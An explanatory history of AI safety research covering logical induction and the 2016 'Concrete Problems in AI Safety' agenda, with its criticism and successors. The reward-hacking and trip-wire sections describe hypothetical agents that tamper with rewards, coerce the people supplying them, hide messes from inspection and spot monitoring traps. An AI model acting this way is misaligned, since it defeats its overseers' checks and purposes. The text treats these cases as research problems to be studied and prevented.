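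Demski and Garrabrant also gave a different reason for the research. Soares and Fallenstein had presented their problems as worth understanding in order to align AI. Demski and Garrabrant present them as parts of one central mystery, how an agent inside the world can reason and act at all, and say that it sometimes helps to approach research out of curiosity and not only with practical impact in mind. They worry that developers who use confused basic concepts will be poorly placed when they try to build something powerful. They don't expect a future system to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", or imagine that anyone will write one in formal logic. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

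This account is more candid than the original, and it avoids the objection that real AI systems do not work by proving theorems. But it also gives up much of the third test from 2014. If a problem cannot be linked directly to a failure in a real system, it is very hard to tell whether solving it has made any system safer, a question funders would soon raise.

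## Logical induction, the agenda's best-known result

The best-known result of the 2014 agenda concerns logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated chain of ramps and levers, which carries a ball from the input to one of the outputs. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can express that ignorance with ordinary probabilities. Someone who has the full blueprints but no time to trace the ball's path is also unsure where it will come out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help in this second case, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows what it will do. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

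Soares and Fallenstein thought nearly all of a very capable agent's reasoning would resemble the second case, because an agent rarely has time to work out every consequence of a plan or a piece of software. They asked what probabilities such a reasoner should start with, and how it should refine them as it computes more. In September 2016, five MIRI researchers published a partial answer. They defined good reasoning under logical uncertainty and gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition.

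### Why ordinary probability gives no guidance

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replace the box with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also true. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A reasoner who obeys those laws must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits. If φ is false, the reasoner must be equally sure of its negation. The reasoner must therefore give φ a probability of either 0 or 1, but has to compute the digit to find out which.

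A probability assignment is coherent if it respects every logical relation between sentences. Some of those relations have extremely long proofs, so full coherence requires unlimited deduction. A reasoner could instead enforce each relation only after proving it, and until then allow any combination of truth values that has not yet led to a contradiction. But this doesn't determine what probabilities the reasoner should assign before it finds a proof.

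Earlier attempts to answer that question had run into impossibility results. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set of starting probabilities with several attractive properties, and in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no algorithm can compute better and better approximations to it. Their result also ruled out a whole class of solutions. It would be good if a method for assigning probabilities

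- had a computable approximation,
- satisfied a weak form of coherence,
- never settled on complete certainty about a statement that has neither a proof nor a disproof, and
- approached certainty about a general law as it checked more and more of the law's instances, in the limit all of them.

No method can do all four, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the last.

### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* starts from an old argument for the laws of probability. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pointed out that someone who accepts bets at odds that violate these laws is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner hasn't yet worked out. The paper therefore limits the bookmaker's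 computing power too.

The set-up is an imaginary stock market:

1. Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
3. A slow deductive process publishes proven sentences. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
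4. Traders are computer programs. On day n a trader produces a strategy for buying and selling, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. It must do so in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
5. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every assignment of truth values that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

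The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, the trader pays 50 cents each day for a share worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" has a proof, but neither A nor B does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of A and B is true in every remaining case, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

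### A far-off digit of π

The criterion also determines a sensible price for a statement about a digit that nobody can calculate in time. Let the nth statement be "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digit is infeasible for all but the smallest n, even though the statement is easy to write down. The example assumes that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no fast method can pick out a group of them with a different proportion of 7s.

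Now suppose that the market prices each new statement at 50 cents. A trader can proceed as follows:

1. Sell one share of the newest statement for 50 cents.
2. Make no other trades until the deductive process settles that digit.
3. Pay out $1 if the digit is a 7, and nothing otherwise.
4. Start again with whatever statement is newest by then.

Over 100 rounds the trader receives $50 and pays out about $10, so it gains about $40. An early run of sevens might cost it a few dollars. But it never has more than one share outstanding, and only a tenth of the shares pay out in the long run, so its losses are limited while its gains can grow indefinitely. A price stuck at 50 cents therefore violates the criterion. A price stuck at 11 cents does too, because the trader still gains a cent per share on average. At 9 cents, it could make the same profit by buying. The price of the nth statement on day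 n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Much later, when the deductive process settles the digit, the price of that statement will go to $1 or to zero.

The waits in step 2 could be longer than the age of the universe. Their length doesn't affect the argument, because the criterion concerns profit over unlimited time and includes no penalty for waiting.

### What follows from the criterion

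*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical inductors, gives the general form of this argument. If a fast program can identify a pattern in logic and the prices don't come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to make money. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern.

Convergence is the simplest case. Suppose the price of some sentence moved between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time. It has to limit its position, because buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would risk more and more money. If it never holds more than one share, its profit grows without limit while its risk stays bounded, so every price must eventually settle.

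The final prices are also coherent. Theorems end at $1, disprovable sentences end at zero, and the prices of sentences that nobody can prove or disprove obey the laws of probability among themselves. A reasoner could easily get the final prices of theorems and disprovable sentences right by pricing everything at zero and raising each theorem to $1 when its proof appeared. Logical inductors are interesting because their prices improve well before the proofs arrive.

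Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. For any single input, running the program proves it. Let the nth statement be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program would take to run. The prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also approach a total of $1, even while the output is unknown. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

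Calibration means that statements priced near 80 cents turn out true about 80% of the time. Logical inductors are calibrated in the long run whenever the proportion of true statements converges, but that proportion need not converge. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, where each block has its own remote digit of π and all its statements depend on whether that digit is even. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, yet a billion in a row may prove true, and the inductor will then look very badly calibrated until a later block brings the average back toward 50%.

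The theorems on self-trust concern a logical inductor's prices for statements about its own future prices. Roughly, on the condition that a statement's later price will be above 95 cents, the inductor gives the statement a probability of at least 95%. Its current price for a statement also comes to match the price it predicts for that statement at a later date. These results hold even for self-referential sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents". This sentence is true and worth buying if its price is below 80 cents, and otherwise false and worth selling. For large n, the price on day n gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on.

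Logical induction bears on the Löbian obstacle from the 2014 agenda, which is that a formal system cannot prove its own reasoning sound in general. A logical inductor that works from Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove the system consistent either, but it comes to assign probabilities close to 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction exists below a certain length. That length can grow as fast as any computable function of n. The probability that no contradiction exists at any length always stays below 1. Learning therefore gives the inductor a kind of confidence that proof alone can't supply. This shows that a reasoner's beliefs can include limited self-trust, but an agent deciding whether to build a successor also needs a way to choose actions.

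The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, some dating from the 1950s and 1960s. The algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed as theorems. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real, since most of the properties were proposed before it. At its best, progress in agent foundations meant turning a vague question into a definition, proving that something could satisfy it, and finding that it also had desirable properties its designers had not built in.

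### How the algorithm works

The algorithm has to block every efficient trader, of which there are infinitely many. It first combines them into one.

A component called TradingFirm adds one trader a day from a list of all efficient traders. It includes versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and a second component, Budgeter, scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. The version of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets weight 2^−(k+b). The budgets multiplied by their weights add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades.

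MarketMaker then sets the day's prices to limit the firm's profit. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of each share the firm wants to buy and lower the price of each share it wants to sell, keeping every price between zero and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these to keep the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^−n dollars. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

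Brouwer's theorem applies only if traders react gradually to changes in price, so the definition of a trader requires this. Otherwise, a trader could buy the troublesome sentence above at any price below 80 cents and sell it at 80 cents or more, and the market would have no stable price for it.

### What the result leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They don't give a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and candidate prices. A deeper difficulty, with any order, is that nobody can compute how long a logical inductor needs to get a given theorem right. If one could compute this deadline for every theorem, one could test whether any sentence was provable by checking the sentence's price at the deadline. No algorithm can test this for every sentence in a system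 as strong as arithmetic.

The guarantees also don't apply to any particular day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days gives traders only a finite profit. That is harmless in a theory of ideal reasoning, but an engineer wants to know whether a system's beliefs are reliable on the day it goes into use, and the theorems can't establish that.

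The algorithm also does not make decisions. It spreads its computation over all sentences and cannot focus on the ones that matter for a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors could handle the logical counterfactuals that the agenda's decision theory needed.

Garrabrant and colleagues defended logical induction by comparing it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run. Many practical methods share that theory's basic pattern of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for similar methods for logical facts, built from traders that each correct one kind of inconsistency without having to predict anything else. They also hoped that relating a system's shortcuts to a well-behaved ideal would help designers make the system reliable. The case for doing theory first requires that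 people needed the ideal to find the practical methods, but the comparison shows only that an unusable ideal can share their structure.

### Later uses

Ten years later, theorists still use logical induction as a model of reasoning with limited computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's problems, connects it with FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will. A version of FairBot with limited resources either finds the proof within those limits or doesn't, and it can't take into account that cooperation looks likely. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues. The agent would still need a rule for acting on that probability.

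Applications to trained systems are harder to find. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) develops a related idea for language models and proposes it as both a definition of understanding and a training objective. It treats the probability that a model gives to "yes" as the price of a share in the statement. It then examines how much a trader could be certain of winning by buying or selling at most one share in total.

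Suppose a model gives 60% to "the bridge opened before 1900" and 55% to "the bridge opened in 1900 or later". Exactly one of these is true. A trader who sells half a $1 share of each at these prices receives 57.5 cents and later pays out 50, a guaranteed profit of 7.5 cents. The trader can profit too if the model gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. The paper also considers traders of limited ability, similar to the polynomial-time traders in the 2016 work on logical induction.

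The test is much narrower than the logical induction criterion. It covers a finite set of statements whose logical relations are already known, whereas a logical inductor assigns probabilities to every sentence of a language and has to learn the relations over time. A model could also pass the test while being wrong, for example by assigning 90% probability to a false statement and 10% to its negation. Training against such a test could make a model's answers more consistent, but it would not give the model the long-run guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues proved.

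## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, three months before MIRI's team published logical induction, six machine-learning researchers released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agenda of problems that people could start testing on the software of the time. The paper describes five ways a learning system can cause unintended harm. For each, it reviews possible remedies and suggests first experiments.

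Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Christiano's 2015 grant from FLI paid for part of his work on the paper. Amodei, who moved to OpenAI that summer, came to the subject through speech recognition. In an interview with FLI (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016), he recalls that recognisers trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers did very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy ones. He also mentions Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas, partly because of gaps in its training data.

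### Steinhardt's essay of 2015

Steinhardt was a PhD student when he wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), an essay that the 2016 paper credits as an inspiration, along with Christiano's informal writing. Steinhardt concludes that AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge and, tentatively, that it also needs precautions that bridges don't.

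On the first, he argues that machine learning had no good methods for making its products reliable. The trained models were opaque, and engineers could not divide them into parts that worked independently. The models were also fragile. For example, one program for identifying names in text scored 92% on one dataset and 58% on another that looked very similar. Nobody could predict the conditions under which a model would keep working.

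Steinhardt's answer to the second question rests partly on a difference between knowledge and values. A system that has learned something false will make wrong predictions and can use those errors to correct itself, but it may never get a comparable signal that its values are wrong. His list of dangers also included cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons and sudden mass unemployment. He thought MIRI's and FLI's agendas were big steps in the right direction, though he did not necessarily endorse either, and he wanted each group to argue publicly for its choice of problems. The 2016 paper concentrates on his engineering concerns and mostly leaves aside the global catastrophes.

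### Accidents and their sources

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended harm caused by a badly designed AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did unexpected harm. This definition excludes deliberate misuse of a working system. The paper lists abuse, security, privacy, fairness and economic policy as related subjects that also need research.

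*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoids superintelligence because Amodei and colleagues thought that public discussion of AI accidents had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal, and that this led to speculation without precision. They did not claim that such scenarios were impossible. In the Conn interview, Amodei says that Bostrom's scenarios look to him like the paper's five problems in a far more powerful system. He calls his disagreement with people like Bostrom tactical, because he wants problems on which a researcher can run a test, see which part of the worry was right, and try again.

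"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that accidents will matter more over time. Reinforcement learning was spreading, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were starting to control things directly instead of only making recommendations to people.

To sort the problems, the paper asks where in the design process something went wrong. The objective function, which is the formula that the learning algorithm tries to maximise, may be wrong. It may be right but too expensive to evaluate often. Or it may be right and available, while the system still does harm because it has learned too little or from poor data. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems:

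| Source of failure | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through |
| Objective too expensive to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Bad behaviour during or after limited learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
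| Bad behaviour during or after limited learning | Distributional shift | Use chemicals meant for a factory floor in an office |

The sorting matters because different sources need different solutions. More training data may teach the robot about outlets, but if the objective is wrong, even perfect learning from infinite data leads to harm, and a better learner may cause more harm.

### Negative side effects

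Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase and will break it if that is faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner had the same weakness, because it relied on a list of harms to avoid.

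Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general penalty on side effects that would carry over between tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. They expected unplanned changes to be harmful on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them.

The simplest version penalises distance from the starting state. The robot maximises its task reward minus λ × d(sₜ, s₀), where s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is its state at time t, d is some measure of the difference between them, and λ is the penalty's weight, chosen by the designer. Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points, a detour around the vase loses 1, and a broken vase adds 5 to the penalty. Leaving out the penalty for moving the box, which is the same on either route, the direct route scores 10 without the penalty and 5 with it, while the detour scores 9 in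 both cases, so the penalty makes the robot take the detour.

Now a colleague comes in and moves a chair. The room is further from its starting state, so the robot's score falls, and it can raise the score by putting the chair back or by keeping people out. This penalty gives the robot a reason to resist every change, whatever the cause.

A better version compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had followed some passive policy, such as standing still. The colleague moves the chair in both cases, so the chair no longer counts against the robot. But it isn't always obvious what "passive" means. A robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop it. If a policy is already known to be safe but inefficient, the designer could use it as the baseline and let the robot improve on it cautiously.

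Both versions also depend on how the robot describes the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description records the angle of each blade, but not if it records only that the fan is on. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter, which the general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. The paper suggests learning the penalty from many tasks, so that a painting robot and a cleaning robot could share what they had learned about furniture.

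A different approach would keep the robot out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. One way to measure this potential is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the state that follows. This is roughly the number of bits the agent could transmit into the future through its choice of action. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and gains some if it gets a key. Researchers usually reward empowerment to make agents explore, but a designer could penalise it instead.

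Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world but does not measure how much is at stake. Amodei and colleagues imagine a button that cuts the power to a million homes. The agent can only press it or not, so the button gives it at most one bit of empowerment. An agent that can choose among 1,024 harmless gestures, next to someone who writes down everything it does, has 10 bits and would therefore receive a larger penalty. The penalty can even encourage damage, because a robot that smashes a vase no longer has the option of smashing it later.

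The paper also concedes that low impact is only a stand-in for what people want, which is for the robot not to harm anyone's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. The paper suggests a first experiment in which an agent has to move a block past vases that are placed differently in every episode, to test whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to.

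### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell's textbook. The evolved circuit that worked as a radio, which MIRI's 2014 agenda used to argue for theory, appears here as an example as well. Amodei and colleagues identify six causes:

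- Partially observed goals. The task is a clean office, but the robot only knows what its camera shows. In theory some reward based on its actions and observations always matches the true goal, but that reward is often too complicated to use.
- Complicated systems. Bugs become more likely as a program grows, and so do exploitable flaws in the reward. Players have found ways to run arbitrary code from inside the game *Super Mario*.
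- Abstract rewards. A reward for something like "tidiness" probably needs a neural network to recognise it, and specially constructed inputs can fool such networks.
- Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach. If bleach use determines the reward, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which brings them more clicks, until a brief burst of popularity has become permanent.
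- Environmental embedding. Something physical has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach can tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

Soares and Fallenstein had raised the last of these in connection with AIXI, and Amodei and colleagues think it is one of the hardest to prevent.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that the same few causes keep appearing in unrelated systems, so research can address them generally instead of treating each failure as bad design that a better objective would fix. The argument is convincing for partial observation and Goodhart's law, which affect almost any measurable target. It is weaker for ordinary software bugs, which engineers already know how to look for.

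One proposed remedy is to make the reward function a learning system too. Normally the reward is a fixed formula, and the agent is free to search for its flaws. A reward function that learns could search for situations that the agent treats as highly rewarding but a person would judge to be bad. It would have to be more capable than the agent, at least at this task, and the paper does not explain how to ensure that.

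An agent that plans ahead could be rewarded for the future state it predicts rather than the present one. It would then be penalized for planning to overwrite its reward function, before it did so. This works only for tampering that the agent predicts. Capping the reward is easier and removes the incentive to pursue unlikely but very large rewards, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still reach the cap by closing its eyes.

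The designer could also plant a tempting flaw, monitor it, and shut the agent down if it exploits the flaw. The paper calls this a trip wire. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious limitation, because a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere. The absence of an alarm would therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour the more capable the agent is.

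### Scalable oversight

The best judge of the robot's work might be its owner after a few hours of careful inspection. Nobody will do that for each of thousands of training runs, so the designer uses quicker signals, such as visible dirt or whether the owner looks pleased. These signals miss problems that a careful inspection would catch, which makes both side effects and reward hacking more likely.

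The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on its performance in all of them. In one version, the rewards it sees are chosen at random. In the version the paper calls most interesting, the agent requests them and has to learn which requests are worth making.

An agent could ignore every episode without a visible reward and learn from the rest, but this would be very slow. It could do better as follows:

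1. Train a model on the episodes with known rewards to predict the reward from what happened.
2. Use the model to estimate the missing rewards.
3. Give those estimates less weight where the model is unsure.
4. Train the agent on known and estimated rewards together.

Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes. The test was whether it could learn nearly as fast as an agent shown the reward in every episode. They expected that it could, because the rewards in these tasks are so simple. They proposed Atari games next, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen questions, such as what reward it gets when an enemy ship explodes.

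They hoped that this arrangement would also encourage openness. A robot that hides dirt under a rug makes its owner's reaction a worse guide to the true reward, so it should learn not to hide the dirt. But this works only if the occasional careful inspection includes looking under the rug. Otherwise, training reinforces the hiding. A learned reward model is also one of the abstract rewards from the previous problem, with errors that the agent can exploit. Christiano, Amodei and others soon tried a related method, learning a reward from human comparisons of short clips.

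Another proposal is a hierarchy in which a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, delegates the details to sub-agents, and rewards them for their work. People would then need to judge only the top-level agent. However, the sub-agents may not serve the goals of the agent above them, and the paper notes in a footnote that this closely resembles the original problem of getting machines to serve people's goals.

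### Safe exploration

A learning agent sometimes has to try actions that don't look best, to find out what they do. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, it picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. Suppose the cleaning robot does this on 1% of its steps and has 100 actions available, one of which puts the wet mop into an outlet. In 10,000 steps it makes about 100 random choices, and on average one of them is the outlet. A bad choice in an Atari game loses some points, but a real robot may be destroyed before it can learn from one.

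Engineers often deal with this by writing safety rules by hand. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things might go wrong and designers can foresee them, but foreseeing them is much harder for a system that runs a power grid.

Researchers had studied safe exploration more than any other problem on the list, and Amodei and colleagues mostly review existing methods. An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator first, but the simulator will leave out some of the real world's dangers. It can also explore freely within a region where recovery is possible. For example, a drone high above the ground can try almost anything because a person or a trusted program has time to rescue it. This method requires knowing where the safe region ends, but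 in an unfamiliar environment the agent may need to explore to find that out.

The agent could ask a person before doing anything risky, but it may need to ask too often, or act too quickly for anyone to answer, which brings back the oversight problem. It also has to recognise which actions are risky. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents a fairly optimistic view that a little knowledge helps a lot with this. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can see that reading a book is safer than approaching a tiger.

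### Distributional shift

A robot trained in factories might try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. We should expect a system to perform poorly in a new place, but the greater danger is that it is confident anyway, so it neither slows down nor asks for help. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a model that often performs well on new data and can detect when it is performing badly.

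In the usual notation, x is the input, such as a picture of the floor, and y is the right answer, such as "dirty". Training examples come from a distribution p₀, and the examples the system handles later come from a distribution p*. One well-studied approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, so p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x). Researchers can then estimate performance on p* from the training examples by giving each one the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), a method called importance weighting.

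A hypothetical dirt detector is trained on pictures that are 80% tile and 20% carpet. It is wrong on 5% of the tile pictures and 30% of the carpet pictures. It is then used in a new building that is 20% tile and 80% carpet.

| | Share in training | Share in new building | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tile** | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 5% |
| **Carpet** | 20% | 80% | 4 | 30% |

On the training mix, the error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. With the weights it becomes 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%, which is the correct error for the new building. The designer needs no labelled pictures from that building, only its proportions of tile and carpet. Training on the weighted examples would also put more emphasis on carpet.

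The method fails when the two places differ a lot. If only one training picture in 1,000 showed carpet, each of those pictures would get a weight of 800, and the estimate would depend on a few examples. If no training pictures showed carpet, the formula would divide by zero.

The assumption may also be false. Perhaps a brown mark on tile meant dirt in the old building but is part of the pattern in the new one. The same picture then has a different right answer, and the estimate of 25% is wrong. Nobody can discover this without labelled examples from the new building, so the safety check may fail silently. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider methods that assume less. One method only estimates how often a model is wrong on unlabelled data, which might be possible even where good predictions are not. It still needs some assumptions, for example that certain errors are independent. Training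 on many different datasets also tends to help, as one of the six had found with speech recognition.

A system that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to decide what to do. It could ask a person, if there is time and it knows what to ask. It could move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a dangerous chemical reaction on a small scale first. The paper describes this problem as mostly unexplored. It proposes a more modest experiment, which is to train a speech recogniser on one standard dataset and have it give well-calibrated confidence levels on noisy and accented recordings.

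### MIRI's place in the paper, and the reception

Amodei and colleagues mention MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute near the end of the paper, under the heading "Futurist Community". They write that MIRI has studied problems of very advanced AI, including reward tampering and counterfactual reasoning, "albeit at a more philosophical level" and with little application to modern machine learning. They focus instead on experiments with practical problems, an approach they believe will be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

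The belief that a remedy tested on a weak agent will hold for a strong one allowed people who disagreed about superintelligence to support the same research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers little evidence for this belief, and its remarks on trip wires point to a case where it might not hold.

Google and OpenAI presented the paper as a turn to practical work. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) calls most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and describes the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) says that many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet, and that some of the problems were already being built into OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments.

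People already worried about long-term risk welcomed the paper too. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) calls it a milestone in setting concrete research objectives, and MIRI called it "very promising" in its newsletter. In a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky (2016) recommends the paper as a guide to the research he would most like to fund. He discloses that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation, so his praise was not independent.

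Oren Etzioni's reaction is more informative, because he had publicly opposed long-term worries about AI. In the Conn interview, Amodei says a news article quoted Etzioni as saying that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought that vagueness had put such critics off, and that they became more receptive once they saw problems they could write papers about. He also said that newcomers and established researchers were asking him how to join in. These reactions don't show whether the proposed remedies work, but they suggest that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made safety a respectable topic in machine learning.

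### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

The main later criticism is that the list describes the wrong kind of accident. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the five problems with real failures, all from before 2020.

For safe exploration they choose self-driving cars, which companies tested and improved on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida after the system failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time,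 but had come to rely on the automation. In both cases the people responsible for using a working safety mechanism failed to use it.

As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. They argue that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them, and that building a system also has harmful effects, such as badly paid labelling work and energy use.

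Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the system from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. They add that Watson did not change its lung-cancer advice for a new drug approved in 2018, because only four of the 55 patients in the supporting results had lung cancer. They imply that this episode explains the end of the Houston project, but it can't, because their own source reported the break with IBM in 2017.

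They conclude that safety research should start from real cases, study mistakes in engineering practice, and give a say to the people a system affects. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later made similar criticisms of the International AI Safety Report.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the paper. Netflix released the records on purpose, and Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident excludes deliberate trade-offs. They had listed privacy and fairness as separate subjects and said that their remedies would not replace testing. Raji and Dobbe also leave out distributional shift, though a white lorry against a bright sky and an unexpected pedestrian away from a crosswalk look like good examples of it. Better perception might have prevented both crashes, however careless the people in the cars were.

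The crashes do count against the remedies that depend on a person. Several proposals in the 2016 paper have the system ask for help or leave time for a rescue, and they treat the person as scarce and expensive but otherwise reliable. The Tesla driver was available the whole time, but people who supervise a machine that almost always works tend to stop paying attention, so a safer machine can get worse supervision. No objective function for the cleaning robot addresses this problem, which particularly affects scalable oversight.

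### Successor agendas

Five years later, Schulman and Steinhardt helped write a second list of problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The arrival of large-scale models partly prompted the paper, which divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety.

Of the original five problems, scalable oversight has the clearest place in the large laboratories' plans. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind has a team for "amplified oversight", a newer name for much the same problem. Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, listed "Evaluation and oversight" as one of its alignment team's areas in May 2026. Outside the laboratories, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre, has a separate heading for scalable oversight.

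The names of the other four problems are less prominent. No DeepMind safety team in the 2025 review is named after side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration or distributional shift, though team names are a rough guide to what people work on. The review mentions robustness to jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's restrictions, rather than to distributional shift. Anthropic's page comes closer to distributional shift when it describes testing whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances.

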